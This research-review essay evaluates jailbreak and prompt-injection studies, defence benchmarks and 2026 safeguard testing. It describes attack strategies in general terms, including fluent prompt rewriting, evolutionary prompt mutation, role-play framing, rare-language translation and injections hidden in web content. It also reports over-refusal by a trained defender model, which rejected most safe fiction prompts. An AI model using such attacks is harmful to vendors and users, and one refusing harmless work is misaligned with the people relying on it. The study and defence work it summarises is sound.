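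A language model's developer can retrain it or add a filter, and an application's vendor can rewrite the instructions, but these measures usually just make an attack less likely to work, because the model has no single faulty line to correct. They are also harder to check than a correction to ordinary code. If an attack still works 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that five retries in a row will fail (0.95^5). To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester would need to see 299 failures in a row, and even then the result would cover only one wording of the attack. David C warned against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always rephrase.

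Responsibility is also divided between an application's vendor, who usually cannot retrain the model, and the model's developer, who does not design the application. *Takedown* (2025), a study of AI agents that write and run code, reported 15 security issues to vendors. Two were duplicates, and vendors fixed another two and gave them official vulnerability numbers. Both fixes concerned how the agents' ordinary software interpreted commands. The vendors considered many of the other issues outside their definition of a security flaw because the attack began with a user's action.

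Vendors can also use protections that do not depend on the model's judgement. David C recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, so that a model reading a stranger's email, for example, has no more privileges than the stranger. The same approach would work against the weaknesses HouYi found. A daily limit on each user would cap Parea's losses even if every injection succeeded. Leaked instructions would do less harm if vendors kept secrets out of them.

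### Whether to publish

Supporters of publication often argue that attackers already have the methods. The jailbreaks in the May 2023 study, for example, were already public. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (2024) used this argument to justify releasing a new method in full, after OpenAI and Anthropic had been warned. It added that openness now could prevent worse attacks on more capable models later. Publication also lets other researchers check the results and gives developers of defences realistic attacks to test against.

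The case against publishing is strongest for working tools and exact prompts, because they save attackers effort and a warning to the vendor may not lead to a complete fix, however long the researchers wait. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chatbots' safeguards hold up over long conversations, withheld its exact prompts for this reason and described only the general strategies. It also did not notify the vendors, on the grounds that the weakness was already well known and not specific to any one model. That is a fair reason not to treat the weakness as a new discovery, but a vendor could still have learned from the prompts that worked.

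Most readers can assess a study from its design, its success rates and a general account of the attack. Publishing the HouYi tool is harder to justify, because most readers do not need it and its users can run it against live products whose vendors may not have fixed anything. Other researchers need working attacks, but they can get them without a public download. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious agent skills that appears to be a retitled paper by Liu, Deng, Li and others, releases its labels and analysis to everyone. Researchers who want the full malicious samples must give their affiliation and purpose and promise not to pass them on.

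## Whether defences work, and what others have made of the findings

A company that cannot retrain the model behind its product can still add a defence, such as a filter or a second model that checks the first. Xu and colleagues tested seven such defences in 2024, and only one stopped most jailbreaks without blocking many harmless requests. Li has since helped develop a training method that made the model better at resisting jailbreaks but also made it refuse too much. By 2026 expert testers needed hours instead of minutes to break the best-protected chatbots, but they still succeeded.

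### Seven defences and two kinds of error

Xu and colleagues doubled an earlier set of forbidden questions from 30 to 60, with ten in each of six categories. They ran nine published attacks on Llama-2 and Vicuna, two small open models, but only seven on GPT-3.5, because the other two need access to a model's internals. Testing GPT-3.5 alone took 79,314 queries, and the team left out GPT-4 because of the cost.

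They then put the jailbreaks that had worked through each defence, along with 805 harmless requests, and measured two rates:

Defence passing rate = jailbreaks let through ÷ jailbreaks tested

Benign success rate = harmless requests let through ÷ harmless requests tested

A good defence has a low passing rate and a high benign success rate. Either is easy to achieve alone. On Llama-2, an open-source filter called Aegis let through no jailbreaks, but it also blocked all 805 harmless requests.

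| Defence | Approach | Harmless requests let through | Jailbreaks let through, Llama-2 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bergeron | Second language model looks for danger | 98–99% | 12.2% | 29.1% | 16.9% |
| RA-LLM | Random changes to the prompt | 76–88% | 42.9% | 40.6% | 48.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | 69–76% | 39.2% | 41.5% | Not tested |
| SmoothLLM | Random changes to the prompt | 89–94% | 38.1% | 65.2% | 64.6% |
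| LLM Guard | Open-source filter | 99% | 54.6% | 63.5% | 64.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | Content classifier | Over 99% | 92.0% | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Aegis | Open-source filter | Under 1% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

Each figure in the jailbreak columns is the average of the rates for the separate attacks. The Llama-2 column leaves out one attack that never worked on that model, because there was nothing to test the defences on. The paper instead counts that attack as 0%, which lowers Bergeron's average to 10.8%.

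Results vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The perplexity filter measures how unlikely a piece of text is, so it catches the near-gibberish that some automated attacks produce. On Llama-2 it stopped all 54 jailbreaks of that kind, but it let through 112 of the 119 from PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes fluent prompts.

Bergeron did well compared with the other defences, but it still missed nearly three in ten jailbreaks on Vicuna. Xu and colleagues also warned that running a second model is expensive. Still, a defence adds to the model's own refusals, and the two together can be quite strong. The jailbreaks from the May 2023 study worked in 5,000 of 23,100 attempts on GPT-3.5, and Bergeron missed 314 of those, or 1.4% of all attempts. On Vicuna, which refused much less on its own, the equivalent figure was 18.2%.

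These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the attacks had no chance to adapt to them. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) criticises much of the field on these grounds, arguing that running fixed attacks against a fixed model finds real weaknesses but captures only one moment in a contest between attackers and defenders. *CoDeL* (2026), which trained a defence against prompt injection of AI agents, provides evidence for this. Against a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds of training. When the attacker kept learning too, the rate took ten rounds to fall from 29.4% to 3.2%.

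### How Llama-2 scored both 83.3% and 3.3%

Xu and colleagues tried each of 77 jailbreaks on Llama-2 five times for each of the 60 questions, making 23,100 attempts in all. They got a forbidden answer at least once on 50 questions (83.3%), but only 767 attempts (3.3%) succeeded.

There were 385 attempts on each question. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of succeeding, the chance of a given question surviving them all would be about two in a million. Ten survived, so the questions must have differed a lot in difficulty. Five of the ten were about harmful content, four about adult content and one about privacy.

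The at-least-once rate is also more sensitive to labelling mistakes, because a single refusal mislabelled as a success in 385 attempts is enough to mark a question as broken. The study produced 199,427 responses, too many to read, so the team trained a classifier to label them. Its labels matched human labels 92% of the time, compared with 87.4% for GPT-4. If the classifier had mislabelled just 0.3% of refusals as successes, it would have marked about 69% of unbroken questions as broken (1 − 0.997^385), while adding only about 70 to the 767 successes. The team later checked another random sample by hand but gave no false-alarm rate.

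When the prompts did not fully follow Llama-2's expected chat format, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded rose to 13.9%, and at least one attempt succeeded on each of the 60 questions.

The same jailbreaks succeeded in 57.0% of attempts on Vicuna and 21.6% on GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues attributed Llama-2's greater resistance to its safety training, noting that Vicuna is a further-trained relative of Llama but was much easier to break. That is plausible, since the two models share so much else. But they compared two finished models without varying the safety training itself, and they used a single question when they looked more closely at why the models differed.

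The GPT-3.5 result also helps explain why the two 2023 studies disagree. Xu and colleagues appear to have used OpenAI's developer interface, as the May 2023 study did, but with a version of the model from that November. Their rate of 21.6% is close to MasterKey's 21.12% on ChatGPT and far below the May study's figure of about 83%. If extra filters on the chatbot had caused most of the drop, the rate through the developer interface should have stayed high. This suggests that changes to the model caused most of the drop, although the questions and the judging also differed and OpenAI had had four more months to work on the model.

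One of the paper's main findings is that attacks with access to a model's internals did worse than ready-made prompts. On Llama-2, two such attacks succeeded on 17 and 8 of the 60 questions. The step limit may explain part of this, since the team capped most of the generated attacks at 75 steps and had to allow one of them 500 on Llama-2 before it had much success.

### Li's later work on attack and defence

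Li has since worked on both attacks and defences. Li's ACL Anthology page lists TombRaider (2025), a jailbreak that exploits models' knowledge of history. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time on undefended models and over 55.4% of the time against defences.

The newer project is a defence. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. Li is the third of the six authors, all at UNSW. The attacker rewrites forbidden requests without having seen any existing jailbreaks, and learns from a reward:

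Reward = bypass score × intent score

The bypass score is Souly and colleagues' measure of answer quality. For the intent score, another model judges whether the answer still serves the original request. Multiplying the two penalises a rewritten request that gets an answer by dropping the harmful part. Such a request might score 0.9 for bypass and 0.1 for intent, giving a product of 0.09, whereas the average would be 0.5.

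The defender was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. At first it complied with every rewrite in its training set, which was a problem because the training method works by comparing better and worse answers to the same prompt. A first stage of training still got it to refuse 48% of the rewrites. The team then sampled many answers from this partly trained model, kept the best refusals, and trained the model on those together with helpful answers to ordinary questions.

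Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender against five attacks it had not met in training, using two sets of 100 questions. The average harmfulness score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272, and the drop varied widely between attacks. On one question set, the score fell by 74.9% for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutation, but by only 19.9% for PAIR, which reads each refusal and tries again, whereas the defender had trained only on single messages. Translating prompts into less common languages worked slightly better than before on one set, though the score was still only 0.115.

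The team also repeated the training with jailbreaks from PAIR instead of its own attacker's rewrites. The average score then fell by 28.6%, which is decent evidence that the choice of training attacks affected the score.

The defence led to many refusals of harmless requests and lowered the quality of answers. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it refused 55.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which superficially resemble dangerous ones, including 23 of the 25 set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of answer quality marked out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

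Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this cost comes with the benefit, because most jailbreaks use fictional framing. They cite the May 2023 study, in which nearly all the jailbreaks involved pretending. But in a separate test, handwritten role-play jailbreaks still worked against the defender 27.8% of the time, which weakens their argument. They acknowledge that the model reacts to the framing of a request instead of the user's intent.

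Over-refusal may be avoidable. *FORK* (2026) also trained an attacker and a defence in turn. Attack success fell from 51.0% to 32.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed under attack rose from 58.1% to 64.1%. Those figures come from the tasks used in training, so results on new tasks could be worse.

### Who has reused the work

Much of the visible reuse comes from the team itself. Xu and colleagues took the most productive set of jailbreaks in their comparison from the May 2023 study, and Liu, Deng and Li were authors of both papers. Souly and colleagues reused six questions from the 2023 studies, although they criticised the scoring.

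Two more independent researchers, Suri and McCrae (2025), used HouYi in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* to test Jatmo, a defence developed by another group. Jatmo takes a model not trained to follow instructions and teaches it a single task, in the hope that it will treat an injected command as ordinary text. Suri and McCrae trained three small models this way to summarise product reviews, then sent each model 72 attacks of each of two types.

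| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Overlap with reference summaries (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, without Jatmo | 100% | 0.88 |
| Qwen 4B, with Jatmo | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| Llama-2 7B, with Jatmo | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 0.5B, with Jatmo | 9.7% | 0.29 |

Suri and McCrae concluded that Jatmo helps against injection but does not fully prevent it, and that models which summarise better are easier to hijack. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak because it comes from only four models, and GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so its own summarisation score was bound to be high.

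Their experiment supports HouYi's usefulness as a source of attacks, but it did not retest the 86.1% result on commercial applications. They also changed the tool considerably. HouYi used an OpenAI model to judge each attempt, which they found costly and often inaccurate, so they replaced it with a simple check for a set word or a date, and wrote new variants of the attacks. Their paper credits HouYi with high success rates against Vicuna and Llama-2, although Liu and colleagues' main test was on commercial products.

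### Disputes over what to measure

Li's later work has moved away from how the 2023 papers counted success. In CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues use Souly and colleagues' score as their main measure because, they say, yes-or-no success rates overstate how well attacks work.

*Peer Pressure* (2026), a study that trains attackers and defenders together, points out that if the same model supplies the training signal and judges the final test, the success rate partly measures that model. A version of this objection applies to CHASE, because the scoring method that shaped its training also produced its headline result. The team also ran a second test with a different judge, in which direct requests and two kinds of ready-made attack never succeeded. The 27.8% figure for role-play jailbreaks comes from the same test.

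Even with a perfect judge, a count of successes doesn't measure severity, because it gives a rude story the same weight as working help with a weapon. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use. The proposal is modelled on CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

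Counting both kinds of error is now less controversial. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top. Counting only refusals would have put Aegis first in 2024. The index gives refusals more weight. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it avoids the borderline requests where over-refusal is hardest to judge.

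### Safeguards in 2026

The best evidence that safeguards have become harder to break is how much longer experts now take to break them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's testers searched each one for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many forbidden requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method for the first system, and more than seven hours and a new method for the second.

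This comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not establish a general trend. The UK AI Security Institute found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic public jailbreaks, and that safeguards in other subjects were often much easier to break. It also found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It credited the improvement to companies' efforts, including extra monitoring and faster fixes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar approach, with layers of training, isolation, blocking and monitoring.

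In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000.

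A model that withstands one group of testers may still fail against others. According to the security company F5 (2026), the US Commerce Department suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June over a jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* newsletter later reported that the restrictions had ended.

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces them against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT.

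No model has proved unbreakable in public competitions either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 24 models that competitors attacked in November 2026. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance, an attacker would need about 230 tries for a 50% chance of success. These rates are not comparable with the 2023 figures, because competitors wrote new attacks for the current models, whereas the early studies mostly reused old ones.

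Agents that read web pages and files are also exposed to prompt injection by third parties. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that, by OpenAI's figures, one of the company's models resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. At the latter rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 24 of them would have about an even chance of at least one success. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on models from every provider tested.

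A perfect score can also depend on which attacks the testers thought to try. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. Even if the 72 scenarios had been a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would have been consistent with up to about 4% of possible attacks working, and Rehberger was free to look for one that did.
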